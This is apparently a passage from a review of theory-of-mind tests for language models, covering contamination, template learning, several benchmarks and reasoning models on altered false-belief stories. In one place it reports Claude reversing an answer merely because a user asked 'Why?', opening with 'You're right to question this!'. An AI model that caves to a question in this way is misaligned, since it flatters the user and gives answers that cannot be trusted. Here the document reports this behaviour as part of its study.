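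People often failed on transparent containers too, so a model's failure there is poor evidence that it learned a template from its training data, unless people learned the same one. The wording may also contribute to these failures. The team's standard story states that Lucy doesn't know what happened in the kitchen while she was away, which steers a reader towards the original place even if the juice is now visible behind glass.

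The faux pas test shows more clearly what new items can miss. The right answer to the scored question, whether the speaker knew, is "no" in every story, old or new, so a model can score 100% by always answering "no". LLaMA2-70B scored 100% on the published items in all but one session, which was better than people, and did about as well on the new ones, so the comparison gave no sign that it had seen the published items before.

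The team therefore wrote six more stories, each with three endings, and asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or did not know. In one, Amanda is at a school reunion and meets Michael, who had been an awkward boy who wrote poetry. She says she hopes the awkward poet from her English class isn't there, which suggests that she doesn't recognize him; or she asks where the bar is, which suggests nothing either way; or she asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she does recognize him. People and GPT-4 adjusted their answers to all three endings. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the question about the bar from the one about poetry, and it answered in every case that somebody had said something they shouldn't have. Its perfect score had come at least partly from a tendency to answer that the speaker didn't know.

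A false-belief template could work in the same way. New stories with the old plot would not reveal this, even if researchers kept them off the web. Stories that differ from the original to varying degrees would have a better chance. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn and colleagues gave 11 models newly written versions of standard tests, some closer to the originals than others. Large models such as GPT-4 passed the original version of a harder Sally-Anne test, about what one character thinks another believes, but sometimes failed reformulated versions.

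### What 41 open models learned from language

Researchers can study open-weight models more closely than GPT-4, and some developers also publish the training data. Trott and colleagues used 41 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5) to study how far the patterns of ordinary language explain people's answers to false-belief stories.

On the balanced passages, where always naming the original place scores 50%, the average model scored 56.4%. All 41 models probably trained on some version of the classic stories, which are widely available, yet most did little better than guessing. Exposure to the plot was not enough for them to distinguish a character who saw the move from one who didn't.

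Larger models were more accurate, by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a clear difference. If scores depended mainly on how many false-belief stories a model had read, one might expect the amount of text to matter more, but it is only a rough measure of the number of such stories. The relationship with size was also uneven, with the best scores coming from OLMo 2 models with 13 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest models tested.

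The team used each model as a baseline for comparison with people. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* explains that a language model's probabilities reflect what a reader could predict from language alone. If those probabilities fully account for people's answers, language exposure could in principle be enough to produce human belief reasoning. If knowing whether the character saw the move still helps predict people's answers, people must be using something else as well.

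Trott and colleagues predicted participants' answers in their 2022 study from a model's probabilities and the wording of the passages. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for all 41 models. The best-matching model, an OLMo 2 model, accounted for only 26% of the variation in participants' answers between passages. Whether the character had seen the move affected participants' answers more than any model's.

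The effect of the word "thinks", which the team had first noticed in GPT-3, gave a different result. The word pushes people as well as models towards the original place, and its effect on people was in the middle of the models' range. Language patterns can therefore explain why "thinks" suggests a false belief, but in these models they don't fully explain how people use information about who saw what.

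The result also roughly limits how much contamination could have contributed, because anything these models learned from published false-belief stories is already part of their language patterns. That limit applies only to models of this kind. The team left out the leading closed models, which it expected might do better.

When training data is open, researchers can search it for false-belief stories and check whether models trained on more of them score higher. Li and Flanigan tried a similar search for their own tests in the small instruction sets used to train Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models built on LLaMA. They did not search the much larger web text because they had to inspect the matches by hand. Vicuna's instruction set contained 33 examples of a test called RTE, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on that test. Alpaca's set contained eight examples of another test, on which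 it scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA. But Alpaca also gained 24.2% on a test for which they had found no examples. Finding Sally and Anne stories in the training data would likewise confirm exposure without showing how much the stories raised a model's score.

### Recall and template learning

Memorizing particular test items can't explain most of the models' successes. GPT-4 did well on stories that Kosinski's assistant had written privately, and all three models in the main comparison by Strachan and colleagues were near perfect on new false-belief stories. Writing new stories with the old plot therefore does little to restore the test's ability to discriminate.

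The recitation test, the dates and the new items are all compatible with template learning, but they don't demonstrate it, because a model that tracks beliefs would produce the same results. Stories that people pass and models fail are better evidence. In the clearest of the altered stories, Mia calls or texts Lucy to say that she is going to move the orange juice, and Lucy believes her. People generally understood that Lucy would look in the new place, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to answer that she would look in the old one.

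GPT-4 had handled a very similar phone call in most of Kosinski's tasks, but there the call came after the move. In the orange juice story, Mia announces the move beforehand, and the text apparently still states that Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was away. GPT-4 may have taken that sentence literally. People mostly ignored it, presumably because they remembered the message.

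## New benchmarks and how quickly models caught up

New stories with the old plot do little to counter template learning, so several teams have built larger tests that also change the plot, format or scoring. Researchers call such a test a benchmark when its questions are fixed and its scores can be compared across models. Some benchmarks have continued to distinguish between models for much longer than others.

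### Stories assembled by a program

ToMi was published in 2019, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 did little better than guessing on it in 2022 and 2023. It replaced earlier machine-generated tests that, according to *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering* (2019), models could solve without theory of mind by exploiting regularities in the data. Le, Boureau and Nickel created ToMi with a program that tracks every character's beliefs as it generates a story. The program varies the order of events and discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers with a true belief, a false belief, and a false belief about what someone else believes.

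In a typical ToMi item, two people enter a room where a hat is in a drawer, one of them leaves, and the other moves the hat to a box. The model must then say where the person who left will look for the hat. The best methods of 2019 had done well on earlier tests but failed on this one.

ToMi's stories still use a small stock of sentence patterns, which a model can learn. Other researchers later had GPT-3 reword all of them. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, still scored at most 73% on the reworded version six years after ToMi's release. It did far better when the character's belief was false than when it was true.

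### BigToM and its causal template

*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) introduced BigToM, a benchmark of stories that GPT-4 wrote by filling in a template, one sentence per slot. The template has a slot for each step that leads to a belief: the setting, what the character wants, what she does, an event that changes the situation, and whether she perceives it. Combining the sentences from each of 200 filled templates in 25 ways produced 5,000 items.

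In one story, Noor is working as a barista at a busy coffee shop when something changes, such as a coworker swapping the milk in her jug. She sees this happen in one version and not in another, and the model has to say what she believes or what she will do. Other versions give her action and ask what she must have believed. Because two versions can differ in a single sentence, a model that always answers that the character is wrong scores no better than guessing.

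By February 2025 BigToM had stopped separating models. Kim and colleagues tested 14 models and settings without special prompting, and all scored between 94% and 99%. They used a cleaned version of the test because they had noticed incoherent stories and wrong answers in the original. To make it, they asked 510 people online to answer 600 randomly chosen items and kept the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. Removing items that people also found unclear may explain some of the high scores, and they are not comparable with results on the original set.

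Scores also depended on the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 98% when it answered directly but 74% when told to reason step by step, a drop that Kim and colleagues don't explain.

### FANToM's conversations

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) replaced the story with a conversation in *FANToM*. They argue that stories are condensed and tend to give away what matters, for example by stating outright that Carlos did not see something and so does not know where the apple is. In a conversation, the reader has to work out who heard what.

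FANToM has 256 conversations among up to five people, written by davinci-003 and checked by human annotators. In one of them, Kailey leaves to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells the others that she has a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and the model has to answer six kinds of question:

- what breed Kailey would think the dog is, in the model's own words
- the same question with two answers to choose from
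- which characters could correctly say what breed the dog is
- whether each character could do so, yes or no
- which characters know that Linda has a golden retriever
- whether each character knows this, yes or no

All six question types depend on who was present, so a model that tracks this should get them all right. The strictest score counts a set of questions as correct only if every answer is. The wrong answers were written to share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so that a model relying on matching words would choose them. Strictly speaking, Kailey has no belief about the breed, true or false. Many of FANToM's questions therefore test whether a model can track what a character doesn't know, which is closely related to tracking false beliefs but not the same.

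When FANToM was released, computer science students got 87.5% of the sets entirely right, though they tried only 32 sets and skipped the free-response and yes/no questions. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, scored 26.6% in June 2023 and 14.8% in October, although its version label had not changed. Llama-2 and two other open models scored below 1%. The highest model score was 53.7%, from Flan-T5 XL, an open Google model that the team had trained on FANToM conversations about other topics. It did about as well as people on individual types of question, so training on similar items helped much more with single questions than with getting a whole set right.

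Scores had risen by 2025, but not to anywhere near the ceiling. Kim and colleagues gave the same models both benchmarks, and these are some of the results:

| Model | BigToM, average | FANToM, all linked questions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 98.0% | 40.7% |
| o1-preview | 98.3% | 44.4% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 98.8% | 37.9% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 97.2% | 1.9% |
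| DeepSeek R1 | 96.8% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94.0% | 0.0% |

The FANToM figures come from a sample of 64 conversations, so a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. They are also no longer new. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wanted to run the benchmarks on later reasoning models for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), but found it too expensive and reprinted these scores instead.

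### Why BigToM reached its ceiling and FANToM did not

Scoring accounts for part of the gap. De Haan and colleagues suggest that FANToM penalizes inconsistency because a model has to get a whole group of questions right. The 2025 sample had 1,086 questions, or about 17 per conversation. If GPT-4o answered 88% of them correctly and its errors were random, it would get every question right in about 11% of conversations, which matches its actual score. At 98% per question, its score on BigToM, it would do so in about 71% of conversations, so FANToM's individual questions must also have been harder for it.

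One likely reason is that BigToM states what the character perceived and FANToM doesn't. Kim and colleagues' own method, thought-tracing, gives some evidence for this. At each step of a text, the model writes down what a character perceived, proposes several hypotheses about what she believes, and weighs them by how well they explain her actions. This raised GPT-4o's strict FANToM score from 11% to 42%, and to 55% with step-by-step reasoning added. Without the perception step, GPT-4o lost 17 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 21. Pi and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 that Anna recognizes the ice cream.

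The benchmarks also differ in length. Even the short FANToM conversations run to about 300 words, and models did worse on the full ones, which suggests that finding the relevant passage is a separate difficulty. Nobody seems to have varied these features one at a time. Scoring BigToM in linked sets, or adding a sentence to FANToM about what Kailey missed, would show how much each one matters.

How long each benchmark had been online does not explain the difference. BigToM came out in June 2023 and FANToM in October, and both had been public for more than a year when Kim and colleagues tested the models.

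### Searching for stories that models fail

ExploreToM, from December 2024, is close to the generator that Ullman had refused to write. It uses A\*, an algorithm that extends the most promising candidates first, to search for stories that are hard for models (*Explore Theory of Mind*, 2024). A program builds each story from simple actions and records what every character knows after each action, so it can also produce questions and correct answers. A language model can then turn the list of actions into smoother prose.

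In one example, Anne and Beth are in the kitchen when Beth salts an apple. Beth leaves and texts Charles that the apple is salted, and Charles then comes in. One question is whether Anne knows the apple is salted. She does, because she was in the room.

GPT-4o scored as low as 9% on some kinds of ExploreToM story. ExploreToM searches for difficult stories, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4o would fail 91% of ordinary ones. Researchers can run the search again when models have learned the old stories, which is an advantage over a fixed set of questions.

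The same program can produce training data, and training on ExploreToM's stories raised scores on well-known theory-of-mind benchmarks by up to 29 percentage points. The paper presents this as a way to teach models an ability that ordinary text seldom requires, and the gain on other benchmarks is some evidence that it works. But those benchmarks also rely heavily on characters who leave and miss something, so the models may have just become better at handling that kind of story. In either case, a model can improve greatly on a published test without training on any of its items, so a search of its training data for those items would find nothing.

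### CogToM's older and newer tasks

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks, four of them new and the rest adapted from across developmental psychology, with 8,513 items in Chinese and English. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The team wrote a few examples of each task, GPT-5.1 generated more, and 42 graduate students checked the results.

Overall scores rose steadily with release date. The Llama-2 models of 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, and the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage because it wrote many of the questions and the researchers revised or discarded items where its answer differed from the annotators'.

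Tong and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all 22 models on each question. Questions from tasks that earlier benchmarks had already used clustered at 90–100%, while questions from tasks new to such benchmarks were spread much more widely, with a substantial share below 60%. One of the new tasks, based on the story of the blind men and the elephant, requires the model to recognize that a character who perceives something through only one sense may get the wrong idea of it. The average score on that task was about 50%.

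Tong and colleagues conclude that CogToM has more discriminative power. It does separate models from one another, but this doesn't show which of them have theory of mind, because a difficult reading test would also rank them roughly by size and release date. On questions about what someone else can see, the median score was about 20%, which is below chance. The team rotated the order of the options, so a preference for one position can't explain this. The models may be making a systematic mistake, or some of these questions may work badly as text.

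### Why a ceiling does not show contamination

When nearly every model scores close to 100% on a published test, the scores alone don't show whether the models trained on it, learned only its template, got easy questions, or can really track beliefs.

CogToM uses mostly new questions for the older tasks, written with the help of a model released in late 2025, so models from 2023 and 2024 can't have trained on them. Scores on those questions are still near the ceiling. The models can't have reached such scores by recalling the questions, though they could have done so by learning a template that the questions follow.

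Models don't always score well on published tasks either. They averaged about 60% on another of CogToM's newer tasks, which tests whether a model understands that people can like different things and has been in the psychology literature since 1997. Researchers have written far less about this task than about the Sally-Anne test, so how much a task is discussed may affect scores more than when it was published.

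Ceiling scores show only that the test no longer separates the systems that took it. To show contamination, researchers need a comparison, such as a drop in scores on matched new items.

### Making someone believe something

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) replaced questions about a story with tasks in a simulated building. The model has to move people and objects around the building to reach a goal, such as making Liam believe an object is in the lobby when it is really in the kitchen. One solution is to let Liam see the object in the lobby, send him out, and then move it to the kitchen. Harder tasks involve beliefs about beliefs, or combine two or three goals.

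The team built on ExploreToM's program but did not search for difficult items. For each goal, they also generated a story in which the goal comes about and asked the model questions about the story. The model passed this version only if it answered every question correctly. The team could therefore compare acting with answering on the same problems. There were 440 false-belief problems.

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting |
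|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44 (10%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 (7%) | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 (81%) | 160 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 (81%) | 209 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 (84%) | 148 (34%) |
| GPT-5 | 338 (77%) | 350 (80%) |

The four newer models score within seven points of each other on the questions, but their scores on the actions span 46 points. GPT-5 scores lowest of the four on the questions and by far the highest on the actions.

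Acting also requires planning over several steps, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean poor theory of mind. Opus 4.1 may have known what Liam would believe and still failed to arrange it. GPT-5's results are harder to explain that way. It passed 74 problems only by acting and 62 only by answering. It succeeded at the action 82% of the time when it got the matching questions right and 73% of the time when it got them wrong. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made the acting format easier for GPT-5.

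Forty people recruited online did better than every model except GPT-5, though their lead over Sonnet 4.5 was not statistically significant. They used a visual drag-and-drop interface, and the team had excluded anyone who failed two simple practice tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

The team also reports that the models' success varied more between settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, than people's did, and suggests that the models may rely more on word associations. This evidence is weak for the false-belief problems because, with 88 problems per setting, chance alone could produce about as much variation as GPT-5 showed.

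Tests that require a model to act don't rule out template learning either. The Sally-Anne story shows how to give someone a false belief about where an object is, and a model that knows the plot can act it out. It would need to adapt the plot when the goal is for one character to be wrong about what another believes, or when several goals have to hold at once. Pass rates for both people and models fell as the number of goals rose.

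## Reasoning models on rewritten versions of the altered stories

Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. De Haan and colleagues wanted to know whether this training also helps with Ullman's alterations. His stories, published in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), had been online for more than two years, so newer models might have trained on them. The team therefore wrote a new story for each of his eight alterations.

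### New stories on the old principles

The team tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and Anthropic's Claude. They ran Claude with and without reasoning, since it was the only model whose reasoning they could switch off.

An answer earned two points if both the result and the reasoning were right, one if the reasoning came close or the model changed its mind and explained why, and none if the reasoning was wrong. For most of the reasoning models, graders read the reasoning that came with the answer. OpenAI filters out most of GPT-5's reasoning, and Claude with reasoning off produces none, so the team asked those two a follow-up question, which gave them a second chance that the others did not get.

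In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude without reasoning said that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the team asked "Why?", Claude reversed its answer and earned a point. It began its reply with "You're right to question this!", so it seems to have taken the question as a sign that it was wrong, and the point may partly reflect its readiness to back down.

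Every model got full marks on the ordinary Sally-Anne test. Only Grok 3 mini lost points on the harder version, about what one character thinks another believes. Scores on the altered stories varied much more. Each story came with two questions, so the maximum is four points.

| Altered story | Claude | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok 3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through shoe box | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
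| Jake cannot read the sign | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A friend warns Jake about the label | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Jake wrote the label himself | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Lin phones Adu about moving the flower | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flower moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower is "on" the furniture, not "in" it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper also prints a story that asks about Lin, who moved the flower, but gives no scores for it.

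On the first five stories, Claude earned all 20 points with reasoning on and 14 with it off. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, but does not give them a new kind of theory of mind. The Claude comparison fits this conclusion, but the team acknowledges that it is a loose test. Claude with reasoning off is still a heavily trained chat model, and Anthropic does not release its base model. Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with its base model would be a cleaner test.

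Each change has only one new story, so a single odd question can shift a score considerably. In the sign story, Jake is driving to Leiden and cannot read which way the sign points. One question asks which way he will turn, but the story doesn't give enough information to answer it. GPT-5 scored zero on that question, though the paper says that models were completely wrong only on the last two stories in the table.

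Exposure to Ullman's paper probably doesn't explain the gains. He published the transparent containers and the cat "on" the box alongside the changes that models now handle, so a model that had learned his stories should also get those two right. Exposure may have been uneven, though, because later papers mostly retell the popcorn bag story.

### The flower in the aquarium and the flower on the suitcase

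In the transparent version, Adu puts a flower in a clear plastic bag of water and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves. Adu comes back and enters the room. The story ends with the sentence "He doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away." The model has to say where Adu will look for the flower and where he thinks it is. The expected answer is the aquarium, because he can see the flower there.

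In the other version, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The expected answer is the suitcase.

These are the better answers, but not the only reasonable ones. In the story, Adu enters the room, but there is no mention of him looking around. People don't usually look for something they can see, so asking where he "will look for" the flower suggests that it is out of sight. The closing sentence also suggests this, as a similar one may have done in the stories of Strachan and colleagues. Taken literally, though, the closing sentence fits the expected answer, because Adu can see the flower on the suitcase without knowing how it got there.

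People also often failed stories with these two changes in that study. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on the new stories, so the zeros don't show that the models did worse than a person would.

The closing sentence can't be the whole explanation, because the phone-call story also ends with it and every reasoning model got full marks on that story. In it, Lin calls Adu to say that he is going to move the flower, and Adu believes him. GPT-4 had tended to fail a very similar story about orange juice. The reasoning models also did well on the shoe-box story, which describes the box as see-through "so you can see what is inside".

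So these models seem to update a character's belief when the text states what he was told or what can be seen, but to keep the old belief when they have to infer what he would notice. GPT-4's answers to the stories of Shapira and colleagues had followed much the same pattern.

### Traces that name the test

Claude's reasoning on the suitcase story lists the events in the right order and includes the fact that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. It then states, "This is a classic false belief task", and concludes that he will look on the chest, but it doesn't mention what Adu sees when he walks in.

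The name of the test also appears unprompted in other traces. The flower story was new, so Claude must have recognized the type of story.

De Haan and colleagues consider whether the model learned a misleading pattern from its training data, but argue for a different explanation. They think the two changes look trivial only to someone who can picture the scene. People imagine the flower lying on the suitcase and see that it is visible, while a model has to infer this from the words. *Understanding Large Language Models* makes a similar point about Ullman's transparent bag.

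One of the team's other tests gives this some support. A boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls and bursts, and the flour goes everywhere. His father comes in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini considered that he might be sarcastic but concluded that he hadn't noticed the mess, which seems unlikely if you picture the kitchen.

The picturing explanation does not fit the human results well, however. If the stories are hard because they need a mental image, people should find them easy, since people can picture scenes. But they often got the same two changes wrong.

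Template learning explains the trace more directly, since Claude identified the plot and gave the plot's usual answer. The team objects that pattern matching could not account for the models' improvement on other tests, such as stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm. That is a fair argument that the models do more than match patterns, but it doesn't show that they avoid the template when a story fits it as closely as the flower stories do. The team accepts that it can't rule out such shortcuts.

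A trace may also leave out what produced an answer, and the trace Anthropic displays for Claude may be a filtered summary. A separate question, as with the transparent bag, would be more informative. If Claude agreed that someone entering the room would see a flower lying on a suitcase, it would have the relevant fact but not have used it in its answer to the story.

GPT-5's two points on the transparent containers may be a sign of this. It earned half marks on each question, which could have been for correcting itself when the team asked for its reasons or for giving a nearly correct answer. The table of scores doesn't distinguish the two.

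Models also show their knowledge of the literature when they predict what people will say. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked models to predict how people would answer a question about what Alice will do in a story. Alice puts her violin in the blue one of four containers in a room, and her sister moves it to the red one while she is out. GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for the blue container, but the actual figure was 59–71%.

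GPT-5 cited research findings in between 46% and 62% of its traces, for example that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings typically come from studies with two containers. Relying on them led GPT-5 to overestimate people's performance here, although citing research is sensible when the question is about people's behavior.

### Seeing false beliefs where there are none

If reasoning models tend to assume the usual plot, they should do badly on stories in which the character's belief is correct. The flower stories are not a clear test of this, because Adu never simply stays and watches. The reworded ToMi stories include such cases, and Kim and colleagues scored them separately.

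| Model | False beliefs, correct | True beliefs, correct | Difference in naming the outdated place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 points |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 76.0% | 58.0% | 34 points |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 points |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 points |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 points |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 points |
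| o1, medium effort | 96.0% | 45.5% | 41.5 points |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 36.5 points |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5% | 90.0% | 17.5 points |

At high effort, o3-mini got nearly every false-belief question right but only 28.5% of the true-belief questions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. On the true-belief questions, it usually gave the outdated location even though the character knew about the move. A model that assumed every character was wrong would score 100% on false beliefs and 0% on true ones.

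The last column roughly measures whether a model distinguishes the two kinds of story. It shows how much more often the model named the outdated place when the character's belief was false than when it was true, assuming every wrong answer named the other place. A model that ignored what the character knew would score zero, and a perfect one would score 100.

For o3-mini, that figure stays at 28 or 29 points at all three levels of effort, and its average over both kinds of question stays at about 64%. Longer reasoning made it name the outdated place more often in every story but didn't make it better at telling who knew what. On a false-belief test with no true-belief controls, its score would have risen from 62.5% to 99.5%.

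Kim and colleagues report that performance on true beliefs gets worse as reasoning effort increases. De Haan and colleagues point out that o1's score instead rose from 37% to 49%. Even at high effort, o1 got only about half of these easier questions right.

Reinforcement learning is unlikely to be the only cause. Telling GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen 2.5 to reason step by step moved their scores in the same direction. QwQ, a reasoning model, has the opposite bias. Kim and colleagues note that the companies do not release their training data and suggest studying how reinforcement learning affects the trade-off.

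All the reasoning models wrote more on belief questions than on fact questions, and more on the belief questions they got wrong than on those they got right, so haste doesn't explain the errors either. DeepSeek R1 averaged 9.7 separate lines of thought before a wrong answer and 6.2 before a right one.

Some of the fault lies with ToMi. According to *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), its stories contain unintended ambiguities. To tell who saw the object move, a reader has to work out which room a container is in and know that characters stay where they are unless the text says otherwise. A model that loses track of these details will make mistakes, even though it can say where the object really is.

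But confusion alone should lower both scores, and o3-mini scored 99.5% on one kind of story and 28.5% on the other. More likely, when a model can't determine whether a character was in the room, it answers as if the story followed the familiar plot.

The word "thinks" can have a similar effect on models without this training. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, through successive stages of training and found that words like "thinks" made them attribute false beliefs more often, even when the character's belief was true. In the flower stories, the models failed both the question with "thinks" and the one with "will look for", so the word can't have caused those failures by itself.

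### Models released in 2026

A study's publication date is a poor guide to which models it covers. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues published their comparison of language models with people, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, in August 2026, but they collected the data between August and October 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.

One study used games instead of stories, so the player had to anticipate an opponent rather than answer questions about somebody else. In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each round to work or shirk, while the employer, a program that adapted to the player, chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned much less. When the prompt told these three models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, GPT-4.1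 caught up with the human players, but DeepSeek and Gemini still earned significantly less.

That prompt raised the average payoff of all three, but not necessarily by improving their predictions. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance and Gemini worse than chance. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking also earned more, so some of the gain may come from being less repetitive. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adapted to opponents of increasing sophistication and did better than people. Such games have an advantage over stories because a model can't get its next move from a remembered plot, but winning is only indirect evidence that a player attributes beliefs.

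*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results for ordinary belief questions. The researchers wrote 100 new interactions and told each both as a story and as a conversation. The stories include deception, mistaken perception and news that arrives late. The questions range from first order, such as where Amy thinks the cake is, to fifth order. A fourth-order question is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is.

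Such questions are often easier than they sound. If all four people watch the cake's last move and know that the others are watching, the answer is where the cake is. In ToMi, You and colleagues found that only 36% of second-order questions need a separate event for each layer of belief. They built their own questions so that every layer needs one. These are the scores when the models answered directly.

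| Model | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0% | 62.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5% | 33.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5% | 34.5% | 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0% | 49.0% | 14.5% |

Even first-order questions separate these models, because each story contains more than a single unseen move. The decline at higher orders is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because people in a small pilot answered only 33% of all the questions correctly and about 9% of those at the fourth and fifth orders. However, they could not reread the stories, while the models could. Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the decline. When prompted to reason this way, GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 94% of first-order questions about the written stories and 42% of fourth-order ones.

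*EnactToM* (2026) tested somewhat earlier models on tasks in a simulated environment, with results similar to those of Slater and colleagues. On the hard tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro averaged 63% on questions about beliefs and 7% on tasks that required it to act on them. On the standard tasks, it did better at acting than at answering, 39% to 28%.

None of these studies gave Ullman's kind of altered story to a model released in 2026, and no such results seem to have been published for GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5. Testing these models on the new stories would take only about sixteen short questions. But de Haan and colleagues printed the stories in full in January 2026, so models released since then may have trained on them. The paper's appendix doesn't list the answers, though its discussion explains why Adu should be able to see the flower.

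## How long each version of the test told systems apart

Davinci-003 scored close to perfect on Kosinski's original stories before he published them. By January 2026, the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested could handle most of Ullman's changes, but they still failed two of them almost three years after he published them. The dates and scores for each version of the test are below, with 90% or more counted as near the ceiling.

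| Version | Published | Best score then | First model near the ceiling | Time between | Same scoring on both dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic stories | 1983–1987 | no language models to test | unknown; GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B were near perfect in 2023 | 36 to 40 years at most | no earlier score |
| Forty new false-belief stories | February 2023 | 92–93% (davinci-003) | davinci-003, from November 2022 | none; the ceiling came three months before publication | yes |
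| The forty stories, revised, with true-belief controls | November 2023 | 75% (GPT-4) | unknown | unknown | no later score |
| Ullman's eight alterations | February 2023 | none of the eight (davinci-003) | unknown | unknown | no later score |
| The alterations, rewritten as new stories | January 2026 | 71% of the points (Claude, reasoning on) | unknown | unknown | no later score |
| BigToM | June 2023 | 40–97%, depending on the question (GPT-4) | by February 2025, all 14 models and settings tested, at 94–99% | 20 months at most | no |
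| FANToM | October 2023 | 26.6% (GPT-4), or 53.7% for a model trained on similar conversations | none by February 2025, when the best was 44.4% (o1-preview); unknown since | more than 16 months | yes, on a smaller sample |

BigToM is the only version with scores at both the start and end of a real interval, and even that interval, 20 months, is doubtful because GPT-4 was already near the ceiling on the easier questions when *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* introduced the benchmark. These questions ask what a character believes after seeing or missing an event. GPT-4 answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly for 97% of the stories, or 90% when the story also stated the character's earlier belief.

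The hard questions require the model to work backward from what a character does to what she must believe. In one, a pearl diver called Mei spots an oyster. An octopus opens it, revealing that it is empty, and swims away. Mei then dives down to collect the oyster, and the model has to say whether she believes it contains a pearl. GPT-4 got both the true-belief and false-belief versions of these questions right only 40% of the time. People also found them hard, answering 82% of the true-belief versions and 72% of the false-belief versions correctly.

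The high scores of 2025 came from a cleaned set of questions, which probably left out many like the one about Mei because people disagreed about them. The later scores may therefore show little about the part of BigToM on which GPT-4 had done badly.

Many cells are unknown because researchers rarely go back to an old test once there is a newer one. Nobody seems to have published later models' scores on Kosinski's sixteen prompts per story or on Ullman's eight stories. Each end date is when somebody ran the test, and a model may have reached the ceiling well before that. GPT-4o scored 98% on the cleaned BigToM in February 2025, but OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4o in May 2024, so BigToM's interval could be as short as 11 months.

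Scores in different rows are also hard to compare, because each version had its own scoring rules. On FANToM, students answered every question correctly in 87.5% of the question sets, so even careful readers may not reach a ceiling of 90%.

### What a pass was worth

The pass rates also put a rough upper limit on the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass supports the claim that a system has theory of mind. The ratio is the probability that a system with theory of mind passes, divided by the probability that a system without it passes. If we assume for illustration that davinci-003 does not track beliefs, its pass rate estimates the second probability. The first can't be more than 1, so the ratio is at most about 1 divided by davinci-003's pass rate.

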